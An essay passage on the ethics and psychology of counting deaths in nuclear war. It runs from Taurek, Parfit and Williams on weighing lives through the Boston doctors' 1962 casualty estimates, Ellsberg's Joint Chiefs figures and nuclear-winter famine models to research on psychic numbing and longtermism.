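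Parfit also challenged Taurek on unequal losses. Taurek held that a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, and that if he may, so may anyone else who has to choose between the two. It follows that a bystander who could save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm, without losing anything himself, has no duty to save the life, which very few people can believe. The natural reply is that only the man whose arm it is has this permission. Similarly, David may keep his own drug, but this gives an outsider no reason to treat one life as equal to five.

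Taurek's view also has a logical problem. If saving David is as good as saving the five, it is presumably also as good as saving any four of them. Saving four would then be as good as saving five, which is plainly false, because the fifth person would die needlessly. In *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, Muñoz (2022) accepts that Taurek has to give up transitivity, the rule that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. He argues that Taurek's view can survive without it. He may be right, but transitivity is a lot to give up to avoid counting.

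Parfit denied that saving the larger number shows unequal concern: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Suppose a rescuer can save either fifty people or one person, David. A rescuer who refuses to count and tosses a coin is still deciding who dies. If the rescuer saves the fifty, one person dies. If the rescuer tosses a coin, one or fifty people die with equal probability, an average of 25.5. Each of the fifty, whom the rescuer could certainly have saved, now has an even chance of dying. Parfit granted that the toss gives David a chance he would otherwise lack. But David was outnumbered through bad luck, and tossing a coin only shifts bad luck to other people.

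Parfit has the stronger argument in this exchange. Counting lives requires only giving them equal weight, not thinking that one can replace another. A teacher on a school trip counts the children at every stop because none of them is replaceable. But a total gives only the number of deaths, so a planner who looks only at totals won't notice if the dead are always the same sort of people.

### Comparisons a decent person refuses

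Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams complained that a utilitarian will have something to say even about the difference between massacring seven million people and massacring seven million and one.

Williams, who mentioned Kahn by name, described a man for whom some acts are unthinkable, in the sense that they would never occur to him as options. This man also thinks it insane, or at best frivolous, to work out what he would do in a sufficiently monstrous situation. He does not accept that only a coward would refuse Kahn's demand to think about the unthinkable. In his view, moral reasoning needs a minimally sane world, and a choice between massacres falls outside such a world.

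Williams's example gets much of its force from the word "massacring", which makes the person comparing the two figures a murderer choosing how many people to kill. If a consular official could issue one more visa during a genocide, the difference would again be one life among millions, and it would be grotesque for the official to find it too small to think about. The killing is what makes Williams's example repellent, and it is hard to see what is wrong with comparing the two death tolls.

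Williams's two most famous cases are about taking part in evil. Jim, on a botanical expedition in South America, comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers Jim, as a guest, the privilege of shooting one of them. If he accepts, the others will go free, and if he declines, the soldiers will shoot all twenty. George is an unemployed chemist with small children. He could take a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which he opposes. If he turns it down, it will go to a man who would pursue the research more zealously.

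A utilitarian would tell Jim to shoot and George to take the job. Williams expected many people to doubt that the advice to George could be right. He thought that even if Jim ought to shoot, this was not *obvious*, because each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do.

George's position resembles that of a nuclear strategist, who can always point out that somebody worse would do the work. Williams gives George decent grounds for refusing without having to prove that his refusal would save anyone. But those grounds don't show that a chemist who accepts is callous. In the story, an older chemist offers to get George the job partly because the other candidate's zeal alarms him.

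Williams accepted that decent people consider consequences. He thought one could consistently, and perhaps sensibly, believe that any forbidden kind of act could be right if the circumstances were awful enough. Anyone who believes this needs a way to tell when they are, and with nuclear weapons that depends largely on how many people would die.

Stuart Hampshire, another British philosopher, made a broader complaint in "Morality and Pessimism" (The New York Review of Books, January 1973). He argued that a morality consists partly of barriers, above all against killing, which people do not weigh against benefits. In his view, these barriers protect a whole way of life, and someone who breaks one leaves others afraid that nothing is forbidden any more. Hampshire objected to officials who measured deaths on the same scale as everything else, so that they might weigh a group's deaths against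 a large gain in amenity for posterity. He thought that cruelty to undefended civilians in war leaves a stain that no political success can balance.

Hampshire left more room for calculation than this suggests. He accepted that absolute duties sometimes conflict, so that a person has to break one to keep another, and that people may find out what they must do by working out the consequences. He objected to measuring different values on a common scale. A planner needs such a scale to weigh deaths against something else, but not to compare one death toll with another.

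A decent person, then, probably refuses some comparisons. Somebody who seriously works out what they would charge to kill a neighbour has already gone wrong. But neither philosopher gives a government with nuclear weapons a good reason to refuse to compare 20 million dead with 40 million.

### From calculating to doing

Williams also suggested how calculation might corrupt people. They first consider extreme cases in which a forbidden act would be justified. Once they are used to comparing such cases, ordinary cases start to seem different only in degree, and they reason about those in the same way. Williams offered this as a psychological tendency and gave no evidence of how common it is.

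Hampshire thought something similar had happened to governments. He saw a "new abstract cruelty in politics", in which leaders coolly justified massacres and wars by their long-range benefits, and gifted professors supplied the cost-benefit analyses.

Leaders have killed people for calculated benefits, but Hampshire did not compare them with the many leaders who killed out of hatred or for honour. Calculation can also hold leaders back. When McNamara explained to Kennedy why he had rejected a first-strike force, he pointed to the 50 million Americans who might still die.

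Carol Cohn, a feminist scholar, provides vivid evidence of what this kind of work does to people. In the summer of 1984, she attended a workshop on nuclear strategy with 47 other college teachers, then spent a year among defence analysts at a university centre. In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, Cohn (1987) writes that she arrived wanting to know how anybody could think as these men did. She found them unusually charming, funny and decent, and liked many of them.

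Cohn herself changed as she learned to talk about "escalation dominance" and "subholocaust engagements". She found the words fun to use and became less frightened of nuclear war. Eventually she could discuss the weapons for days without thinking about the people they would incinerate.

This is one observer's account of one community, but it carries weight because Cohn came as a critic, resolved to keep the victims in mind, and still failed to. If her experience was typical, the work itself makes people callous, and they need not have been callous to take it up.

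Yet the analysts Cohn met were hardly counting the dead. They usually called human deaths "collateral damage" and the destruction of cities "countervalue attacks". She concluded that their reasoning was centered on weapons, not people. One writer she quotes imagined an attacker who needs two missiles to destroy each enemy missile, and reasoned that the attacker would end up worse off than the victim. That is true if one counts only missiles, but the victim's country might just have suffered a thousand nuclear explosions while the attacker's was untouched.

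Cohn cited casualty estimates to show how absurd it was to call a strike on missile silos "surgically clean". One US agency had projected 2 to 20 million immediate deaths from such a strike, the Defense Department 18.3 million, and a third agency 50 million. By this standard, Kahn's table is rather direct about death, because it puts the number of dead in the first column.

Cohn would still have criticized Kahn. She doubted that franker words would change much, because the strategists were reasoning about an imaginary world in which calm, well-informed leaders exchange carefully measured blows. A strategist can state the number of deaths correctly and still misrepresent how a war would unfold. This is a serious criticism of Kahn's method, but it has little to do with how he felt about the dead.

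Psychologists have some evidence on whether people who approve of lethal trade-offs are colder than others. Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro, in *The Mismeasure of Morals* (2011), gave 208 students dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. Students who approved of the killing tended to score higher on questionnaires about psychopathic traits and Machiavellianism.

But a student might approve of killing to save a larger group because they care a great deal about that group, or because they don't much mind killing, and the answer alone can't distinguish the two. Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski, in *Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations in Moral Decision Making* (2013), separated these motives by adding dilemmas in which the harm would do too little good to justify it. They found that people with more empathy tended to be more reluctant to cause harm, while people who enjoyed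 effortful thinking tended to be more concerned with the overall outcome. A person could be both very reluctant to cause harm and very concerned with the outcome.

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets tested whether people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas predict what they do. They told participants that five mice were about to receive a painful electric shock, and that pressing a button would send it to a single mouse instead. The shock was fake, but the participants didn't know that. Their answers to the hypothetical dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button. People who faced the choice for real were also half as likely to leave the button unpressed as people who only imagined it. Shocking a mouse is very different from bombing a city, but the result casts doubt on inferring how people will act from the calculations they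 make on paper.

### How people judge someone who calculates

People who make such calculations may be distrusted even if they are no worse than anyone else. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied what he called taboo trade-offs, which set something people hold sacred, such as a life, against something ordinary, such as money. In a tragic trade-off, both things are sacred.

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) asked 228 people to judge Robert, a fictional hospital administrator. Some participants read that Robert could either pay $1 million for a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or spend the money on other hospital needs. Others read that he had only one liver for Johnny and another dying boy. The researchers also varied whether Robert saved Johnny, and whether he found the decision easy and made it quickly or found it very difficult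 and thought for a long time. Participants rated Robert and his decision on several seven-point scales, which the researchers combined into a measure of outrage.

| Robert's options | Robert's choice | Outrage after long thought | Outrage after a quick decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnny or $1 million | The money | 5.71 | 5.14 |
| Johnny or $1 million | Johnny | 3.43 | 1.51 |
| Johnny or another boy | The other boy | 3.33 | 4.31 |
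| Johnny or another boy | Johnny | 3.05 | 4.43 |

People thought better of Robert for agonising over a choice between two boys, but worse of him for agonising over a choice between a boy and money, even if he went on to save the boy. Tetlock and colleagues sum up this attitude as "To compare is to destroy." When money was involved, people were also readier to see Robert punished for hesitating. The rating for sanctions such as dismissal was 3.13 if he saved Johnny after long thought and 1.66 if he did so at once.

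Just reading about such a choice seems to affect people. Participants who read about the boy and the money were more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign than those who read about the two boys, averaging 4.88 out of 7 compared with 4.06. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that they may have felt tainted and wanted to make up for it, but the story may also have convinced them that hospitals needed help.

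In the experiment, Robert could have spent the $1 million on better equipment and on salaries to attract talented doctors, both of which help a hospital save lives. If the money would have saved two other children, Robert was choosing between one child and two, and he was right to think hard. The participants had no names or ages for those patients, so the choice looked like one between a life and money. This matters for anyone who counts deaths because many public decisions that look like taboo trade-offs have the same form.

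People also disagree about what is taboo. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked 127 students from political groups about buying and selling things like human organs, votes and adoption rights. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, but libertarians barely minded. Only 12 of the students were libertarians, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the disagreement is a problem for anyone who uses their own outrage to judge whether other people are decent.

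*How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character* (2013), by Clayton Critcher, Yoel Inbar and David Pizarro, suggests why hesitation counts against someone who does the right thing in the end. In one experiment, participants read about men who found a lost wallet. They thought better of a man who returned it at once than of one who hesitated before returning it, and worse of a man who pocketed it at once than of one who hesitated first. They took speed as a sign of certainty, and so of unmixed motives. This fits Robert's case well, since an administrator who hesitates between a child and money seems tempted by the money, while one who hesitates between two children seems simply to care about both.

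Sometimes this inference is correct. *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness* (2016), by Jillian Jordan, Moshe Hoffman and colleagues, reports two experiments played for real money. In one, a player could help someone else either after checking what it would cost or without looking. Another player then decided how much money to entrust to the helper. Players were more likely to help without looking when others could see how they had decided. Those who helped without looking were trusted more, and they deserved it, because they returned more of the money.

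This is the best experimental support for the suspicion of people who calculate, because it concerns how they behaved as well as how they appeared. But the helpers were calculating what helping would demand of them. A friend who does this before agreeing to help is less reliable, but it doesn't follow that a doctor is less reliable for asking how many patients each treatment would save.

Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett studied a kind of calculation closer to Kahn's in *Inference of Trustworthiness From Intuitive Moral Judgments* (2016). Across five studies, participants judged people by their answers to dilemmas such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Participants rated people who opposed sacrificing the man as more moral and trustworthy, and entrusted them with more money in economic games.

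Pushing a man to his death involves more than counting, though, and *The Costs of Being Consequentialist* (Everett et al., 2018) separated the two in four studies with 2,086 participants. People again distrusted those who would sacrifice one person to save more. They were less bothered by someone who gave everybody's welfare equal weight. They would rather not have such a person as a friend or spouse, but didn't mind one as a political leader.

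The largest test took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, with 23,929 participants in 22 countries. In *Moral Dilemmas and Trust in Leaders During a Global Health Crisis* (2021), Everett and colleagues found that leaders lost trust if they endorsed sacrificing some people to save more. They gained trust if they endorsed helping everyone equally, for instance by sending scarce medicine wherever it would do the most good. So people can trust a leader who adds up lives impartially, as long as the leader doesn't propose sacrificing anyone.

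All of this concerns reputation, which Valerio Capraro and colleagues compared with behaviour in *People Making Deontological Judgments in the Trapdoor Dilemma Are Perceived to Be More Prosocial in Economic Games Than They Actually Are* (2018). Other participants expected people who refused to kill one person to save several to be more generous and trustworthy with money than people who accepted. The refusers turned out to be no more generous or trustworthy. Money games with strangers are a narrow test of character, but the refusers had earned their extra trust in the same kind of game.

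People who state death tolls can therefore expect some distrust, especially if they seem to be weighing whether to kill, but that distrust is poor evidence that they are untrustworthy.

### Twenty million dead, compared with what?

One row of Kahn's table pairs 20 million dead with ten years of economic recovery. Whether that pairing is callous depends largely on what someone compares it with.

Kahn mainly compared the row for 20 million dead in his table with the rows below it, such as the one for 40 million. This weighs lives against lives, and it is easier to defend than Taurek's example of the drug, because nobody has to die so that others can live. The larger war would be worse for the extra 20 million people who would die in it.

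Even Taurek could accept such a comparison from a public official. He imagined a volcanic island with many people stranded in the north, a few in the south, and one Coast Guard ship between them. The captain may well have a duty to sail north, because the ship belongs to all the islanders. Before they knew where they would be, they could have agreed to send it to the larger group, since that policy would have given each of them the best chance of rescue. American civil defence belonged to the public in much the same way. In a population of 180 million, cutting deaths from 40 million to 20 million reduces the average person's chance of dying in the war from 22% to 11%.

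Taurek added an exception that closely fits Kahn's plans. If the minority always live in the south and know it, they have little reason to agree to a policy of always sending the ship north. Residents of New York and Chicago knew they lived in the part of the country Kahn's team had assumed an attack would destroy. A government that spent its money wherever it saved the most people might leave the same cities exposed every time, and the totals would not show it. City residents could fairly object to such a plan without accusing anyone of callousness.

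The same 20 million deaths can also be weighed against money. If Kahn's $500 million civil defence programme reduced the deaths in a war from 40 million to 20 million, it would cost $25 for each life saved. This is a taboo trade-off, and Kahn favoured saving the lives. He resembled the administrator whom Tetlock's participants resented for thinking a long time about the cost of a transplant, even though he then paid for it.

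Kahn's question about Europe is harder to excuse. When he asked Americans how many deaths they would accept to keep the promise to defend their allies, he was weighing lives against an alliance. Some would call this a tragic trade-off, because the freedom of Western Europe and the lives of Europeans were also sacred to them. But here a government might choose to accept 20 million deaths for the sake of the alliance, whereas in the comparison with 40 million it is trying to keep the number of deaths down. Hampshire's warning about a common scale applies to that choice, and so does Taurek's point about consent. The people in Kahn's audiences could say what risks they would accept for themselves, but nobody had asked most of the 20 million who would have died, and many of them would have been children.

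## Death tolls used as a warning

Kahn asked his audiences how many deaths they would accept. Opponents of nuclear war also calculated death tolls, hoping readers would find all of them unacceptable. The best-known calculation came from a group of Boston doctors in 1962, who based their imagined attack on the work of the same congressional committee that had heard Kahn testify three years earlier.

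Physicians for Social Responsibility formed around Bernard Lown, a cardiologist who had recently invented the direct-current defibrillator. In March 1961 a colleague persuaded him to attend a lecture by Philip Noel-Baker, a British disarmament campaigner. Lown was then working on sudden cardiac death, which killed an American every ninety seconds. In his memoir, *Prescription For Survival* (2008), he recalls leaving the lecture convinced that nuclear weapons were the greater threat. Within months about a dozen doctors were meeting regularly at his house. According to *The origins of Physicians for Social Responsibility* (Alexander, 2013), they could find no satisfactory study of what the new bombs would do to a populated area, so they decided to write one.

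### Ten minutes for each patient

Their papers appeared in *The New England Journal of Medicine* on 31 May 1962. In the first, the doctors imagined a 20-megaton bomb exploding at ground level in Boston and an 8-megaton bomb at Hanscom Air Force Base, about 20 miles away. They worked out the effects from what had happened in Hiroshima, Nagasaki and Hamburg. Within four miles of the Boston explosion, even deep blast shelters would collapse, and most of the area's hospitals were inside that circle. Out to 15 miles, people in shelters would probably be crushed or suffocate as fires used up the oxygen. Of the 3.3 to 3.7 million people in the metropolitan area, about two million would die at once and another million would be injured, according to Miller (2018) in *Chain Reactions*.

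Lown's memoir describes a larger attack, with ten weapons totalling 56 megatons across Massachusetts, and a smaller Boston population of 2,875,000. A million people die instantly, another million are fatally injured, and 500,000 are injured but likely to live. The death toll is about two million in both accounts.

In the second paper, Victor Sidel, Jack Geiger and Lown asked who would treat the injured. Boston had 6,500 doctors, and about a tenth of them would still be alive, unhurt and able to work. Each would have roughly 1,700 acutely injured patients. If a doctor worked 20 hours a day and gave each patient ten minutes:

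1,700 × 10 minutes ≈ 283 hours ≈ 14 working days

Doctors would need 8 to 14 days to see every injured person once, according to the paper. They would have no X-rays, blood, drugs or beds, and most of the fatally injured would die without seeing a doctor.

These figures do not quite match, since 650 doctors with 1,700 patients each would have 1.1 million patients, but Lown counts 1.5 million injured. Using his total, each doctor would have about 2,300 patients and need 19 days to see them all once. The discrepancy hardly matters, because even if four times as many doctors survived, the first round would take most of a week on Lown's total, and people with severe burns or internal bleeding cannot wait that long. The doctors concluded that their profession had to take up "a new area of preventive medicine, the prevention of thermonuclear war".

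Kahn's team had assumed from the start that an attack would destroy the largest cities, so the doctors' result did not refute his work. The doctors described in detail what that assumption meant for the residents of one such city. Their result was a strong argument against telling Bostonians to shelter in their basements. It had much less bearing on Kahn's other proposal, to evacuate them beforehand, or on his estimate of how quickly the rest of the country could recover.

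Some doctors drew the opposite lesson. *The American Community Looks at Civil Defense*, an article in a New York State medical journal, suggested that adequate preparations could raise the chances of survival to more than 30 to 1, and that doctors were well placed to counter the public's ignorant pessimism. Such odds might be right for a farming county, but they would be absurdly high for central Boston.

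Joseph Garland, the *Journal*'s editor, at first refused the papers as political rather than medical. He changed his mind over a weekend and then had to overcome strong opposition from his editorial board. Lown expected the Pentagon to attack the results. Instead, the authors received nearly 600 requests for reprints from members of the armed services, and the Pentagon asked whether they would become consultants.

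Lown's claim that the papers ended the American craze for fallout shelters is hard to establish, because the craze had peaked during the Berlin crisis of 1961 and was already fading when the papers appeared. He has better evidence of political influence in 1963, when the White House asked the group to place newspaper advertisements in Midwestern states whose senators opposed a treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests. Kennedy's staff clearly thought doctors could persuade people, though the doctors' standing may have mattered more to them than the death toll.

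*A Public Health Concern* (1983), a booklet for the public from the Massachusetts Department of Public Health, later extended the calculation to 20-megaton bombs hitting Boston, Worcester and Springfield. It estimated that the blasts would kill 1,345,287 people and the heat another 1,950,666. Nobody could know such a toll even to the nearest hundred thousand, so this is a clear case of spurious precision by people on the side of peace.

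The booklet also considers a single one-megaton bomb on Hanscom, which would kill about 150,000 people and injure 300,000. It concludes from the two cases that no effective medical response is possible. That is surely right for the three-city attack, which would kill about 80% of the state's doctors. But if half of the state's 11,283 doctors survived the Hanscom bomb, each would have about 53 injured patients, and other states could send help. Thousands of burn victims would still die for lack of specialist care, but doctors could save many others. Whether medicine would be useless depends on the size of the attack, and people who repeat the argument don't always mention this.

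After the Cold War, Forrow and Blair (1998) and several co-authors, including Sidel, returned to the same journal to write about a smaller and more likely event, an accidental launch from one Russian submarine. They estimated that it would kill 6,838,000 people and used the figure to argue for taking missiles off high alert. This was more practical than preventing war in general, because two governments could do it without first settling their differences.

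### Six hundred million dead

A year before the Boston doctors published their estimate of American casualties from a Soviet attack, the US military estimated how many people its own bombs would kill in other countries. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst, was advising the Defense Department at the time. He told Democracy Now! that his friends on the Air Force staff had exact figures for targets and planes, but they told him they had never seen a total for the people their war plan would kill.

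In the spring of 1961, Ellsberg drafted a question that the White House sent in President Kennedy's name to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. The question was how many people would die in the Soviet Union and China if the Chiefs carried out their plan. Ellsberg expected them either to admit that they didn't know or to improvise an absurdly low figure. Either answer would embarrass them and help the Secretary of Defense change the plan.

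Ellsberg (2009) recalls in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* that the Chiefs answered within about a week with a graph showing deaths rising in a straight line from 275 million in the first hours to 325 million after six months. When he asked about the rest of the world, they predicted roughly 100 million more deaths in Eastern Europe, perhaps 100 million in Western Europe, depending on the wind, and at least 100 million in mostly neutral countries such as Finland, Austria, India and Japan. The total of about 600 million excluded anyone the Soviets would kill in return. It also excluded deaths from fire, and Ellsberg believes a realistic figure would have been a billion or more.

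Daniel Ellsberg recalled thinking that "this piece of paper should not exist". He was not a pacifist, and had been working hard to ensure that the United States could retaliate after a Soviet attack. According to the Arms Control Association's review of his book *The Doomsday Machine*, preventing anyone from carrying out such a plan became his overriding purpose in life.

Ellsberg had set out to expose officers who had failed to count the dead, and was then appalled that they had counted them. His reaction is more consistent than it sounds, because he was shocked partly by the total and partly by how unembarrassed the Chiefs were to report it to a president. He inferred that people like that would carry out the plan if ordered to. Inferring what people will do from what they calculate is usually risky, but these officers had also written the plan, trained for it daily and kept aircraft ready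 to take off within ten minutes.

Ellsberg's story, which he published almost fifty years later, also counts against the idea that people will grasp the gravity of a death toll if it is large enough. He saw the graph as a record of planned mass murder, but as far as he could tell, it didn't trouble the Joint Chiefs, who treated it as an answer to a question from the White House.

### Famine after the fires

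Neither the Boston doctors nor the Joint Chiefs considered what smoke would do to the climate. In December 1983, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published *Nuclear Winter*, usually called TTAPS after their initials, in *Science*. They estimated how much dust and smoke a nuclear war would send up and how much sunlight this would block. After a war of several thousand megatons, temperatures on land could fall to between −15 and −25°C. Even 100 megatons dropped on city centres might bring months of frost in summer.

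If TTAPS was right, every earlier casualty estimate had left out deaths in countries that no bomb or fallout would reach, and an attacker might starve its own population even if the enemy never fired back. The paper did not estimate how many people would starve.

The calculation treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and ignored the warmth of the oceans. In *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* (1986), Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported much milder cooling from a three-dimensional model. They thought human extinction was extremely unlikely but still expected serious damage to harvests.

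The most widely quoted estimate of famine deaths comes from *Global Food Insecurity and Famine* (2022), by Lili Xia and colleagues. They ran a climate model for several amounts of soot, fed the results into models of crops and fisheries, and added up the calories each country would have left. They assumed that countries stopped trading food, and that within each country as many people as possible got just enough to survive while the rest got nothing. The last column below shows how many people, out of a world population of about 6.7 billion, would have no food by the end of the second year.

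| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 weapons of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war, about 15 people starve for every one the weapons kill. Some of the assumptions make the toll too low, since no starving country would share its food so efficiently. But the calculation also ignores that farmers could switch to hardier crops, which makes the toll too high.

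The amount of soot is a bigger uncertainty. In *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war with 100 small weapons. They found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to wash it out, and that the climate would barely change. If they are right, most of the 255 million deaths in the first row would not happen. Toon and other nuclear winter researchers replied that the simulated city had too little to burn.

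Distinctions between scenarios are easily lost when death tolls are summarised. In 2023 more than 130 medical journals published the same editorial, *Reducing the risks of nuclear war*, by Abbasi, Ali and colleagues. It said that a war with 250 weapons could kill 120 million people outright, and that a nuclear winter after a war between the United States and Russia could kill five or six billion. Matsubara (2023), in *Raising Our Voices against Nuclear War*, summarised these figures by writing that nuclear war would kill or severely injure between 120 million and 6 billion people. A reader would take that range for one very uncertain estimate, but its two ends describe different wars and different causes of death.

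Official bodies have been more careful. In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the US National Academies traced the effects from explosions to fires, smoke, climate, crops and society. They found large uncertainties at every step and offered no new death toll. The UN General Assembly voted in December 2024 to create a panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war. The Secretary-General appointed its members in July 2025, and their report is due in 2027. In May 2025 the World Health Assembly asked the World Health Organization to update its studies, which date from the 1980s. Medical editors and campaigners had called for this update in *Ending Nuclear Weapons, Before They End Us* (Abbasi, Ali and colleagues, 2025).

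### Do larger numbers move people more?

Psychologists have found reasons to doubt that readers will be more alarmed if a campaigner replaces 360 million deaths with five billion, though the campaigner presumably expects them to be.

In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. The first answer implies paying about $1,111 per life saved, and the second $100. In another experiment, people were more willing to send clean water that would save 4,500 refugees if the camp held 11,000 people than if it held 250,000.

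The researchers interpreted this as psychic numbing, in which people feel less per victim as the number of victims grows. The refugee result supports this interpretation well. The grant result has another explanation, since a funder might reasonably expect $10 million to achieve more when a disease threatens 290,000 people. Ignazio Ziano and colleagues repeated the research with much larger samples in *Numbing or Sensitization?* (2021) and did not find numbing consistently.

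In the most famous experiment of this kind, described in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation* (1993), William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. People who were told the nets would save 2,000 birds a year offered $80 on average, those told 20,000 offered $78, and those told 200,000 offered $88. The price per bird fell from 4 cents to less than a twentieth of a cent. Daniel Kahneman and others have suggested that people picture one exhausted bird soaked in oil and pay to relieve the feeling this gives them, which is much the same however many birds there are.

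There are some reasons to doubt the bird experiment. Exxon paid for the research after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when it had an interest in discrediting surveys that put a price on dead wildlife. The researchers also told people what share of all the birds would be saved, which was under 1% for the two smaller numbers and about 2% for the largest, so all three may have seemed trivial. Richard Carson reviewed similar surveys in 1997 and found that in most of them, people offered more money when more would be protected. They rarely offer ten times as much for ten times as many, but complete indifference to numbers is less common than the experiment suggests.

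In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic compared how much people donated after reading statistics with how much they donated after reading about one person. They paid people $5 for filling in a survey and then invited them to give some of it to a charity. Some read about food shortages affecting millions of people in Africa, including more than three million children in Malawi, and gave $1.14 on average. Others read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and gave $2.38. A third group read about both Rokia and the millions and gave $1.43. If this is right, campaigners who add the number of people affected to a moving story may raise less money.

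The claim that people give more to help an identified victim than a statistical one may not be right. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 tests of the effect in 2016 and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between reading about an identified victim and helping. The effect appeared mainly when people saw a photograph of a single poor child. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2023), by Maximilian Maier and colleagues, repeated parts of the Rokia research with 1,004 people and hypothetical donations, and found no advantage for the named girl. But participants were no more generous towards the millions either, so even this failed replication gives little support to the idea that a larger death toll will produce a larger response.

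### Numbers that mean something to the reader

People do respond to a number when they can compare it with something. In *The Affect Heuristic* (2002), Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate their support for new airport safety equipment from 0 to 20. Equipment that would save 150 lives scored 10.4 on average. Equipment that would save 98% of 150 lives scored 13.6, although it would save three fewer people. People can easily tell that 98% is nearly all of the lives at risk, but few have a sense of whether 150 is a lot of lives to save.

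The Boston doctors' most effective figure works in a similar way. Two million deaths is hard to take in, but anyone who has sat in a waiting room can understand one doctor with 1,700 patients. People in 1962 were also asking whether shelters and hospitals would save them, and the ratio showed that they would not. Geiger (1980), in *Addressing apocalypse now*, insisted that the effects of nuclear war were "neither unimaginable nor unspecifiable", and for questions of that kind he was right.

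Familiar places also help people grasp a death toll. Lown had his twelve-year-old daughter Anne count the hospital beds in Boston's blast, fire and radiation zones, and she had nightmares for years. Medical students still learn to use local figures. The New York Times' *My Generation's Deadly Inheritance* (2025) describes a training session in a New York church basement, where a student explained that a Hiroshima-sized bomb on Washington would kill about 120,000 people and injure 170,000. Ellsberg conveyed the scale of 600 million deaths by calling them a hundred Holocausts, but the comparison helps only people who already have some sense of what one Holocaust was.

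A count still leaves out most of what would be terrible about the event. Fred Iklé, director of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, acknowledged in his foreword to an official report on nuclear war that readers would largely have to supply "the human perspective" for themselves. IPPNW, the international doctors' movement that Lown co-founded, likewise admitted in its *1981 Airlie House Congress Declaration* that the suffering was difficult to describe adequately "even as physicians". It then listed burns, crushing injuries and haemorrhages that nobody would treat.

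### Frightened or helpless?

Even a toll that people grasp can leave them feeling that nothing they do will matter. Lown went from "dread to despair and helpless rage" after Noel-Baker's lecture. The readers who gave less to Rokia after learning about millions of other hungry people may have felt something similar. Daniel Västfjäll, Paul Slovic and Marcus Mayorga tested this in *Pseudoinefficacy* (2015) and found that people felt less good about helping one child when they also saw children they could not help, even though their help did that child just as much good.

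Susan Fiske reviewed surveys of attitudes to nuclear war in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987). She found that most Americans expected such a war to be horrific and did not expect to survive it, yet rarely thought about it and did nothing to prevent it. Those who became activists tended to believe they could make a difference, though activism may have given some of them that belief.

Research on frightening messages in general is more encouraging. In *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (2000), Kim Witte and Mike Allen found that strong fear changed behaviour most when the message also gave people something effective to do. Without that, it tended to make them defensive. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, who combined results from 27,372 people in *Appealing to Fear* (2015), also found that recommending an action helped, but they found no conditions in which frightening people backfired.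 Most of these studies, though, were about matters like smoking, where frightened people can reduce the danger by changing their own habits, which they can't do with nuclear war.

The doctors gave readers more to act on than their bleak conclusion suggests. They said that medicine would be useless after an attack, then asked readers to support a treaty or, in 1998, taking missiles off alert. Ira Helfand, a doctor who has campaigned for decades, told Miller that audiences tend to assume they already know about nuclear war, like young smokers who say they know cigarettes are bad for them. He finds that their pupils dilate once he goes into the details.

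But the message that prevention is the only remedy is wrong for nuclear winter. *Public health and nuclear winter*, an article for public health professionals, points out that people who could not survive a direct hit might well survive the famine afterwards, especially if governments prepared for it. Xia's figure of five billion deaths is partly a forecast of what happens if nobody prepares. Some campaigners will dislike such preparations, as they disliked Kahn's shelters, for making nuclear war look survivable. But many of the people who would starve live in countries with no nuclear weapons and little say over their use, so stored food may be a more realistic hope for them than disarmament.

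## Multiplying small probabilities by billions of future lives

In the largest war that Xia's team modelled, about a billion people would still be alive after two years. Longtermists think it matters enormously whether any such survivors remain, because their descendants could make up most of the people who will ever live. They owe much of this argument to Derek Parfit, who had earlier answered Taurek's case for tossing a coin. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared three outcomes:

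1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit believed that most people would see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people than between that war and one that kills everyone. With today's population of about 8 billion, the first difference is 7.92 billion deaths and the second is 80 million. But he thought those last 80 million deaths would matter much more than all the others. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. If 1% of people survived, they could rebuild, and history could continue for most of that time.

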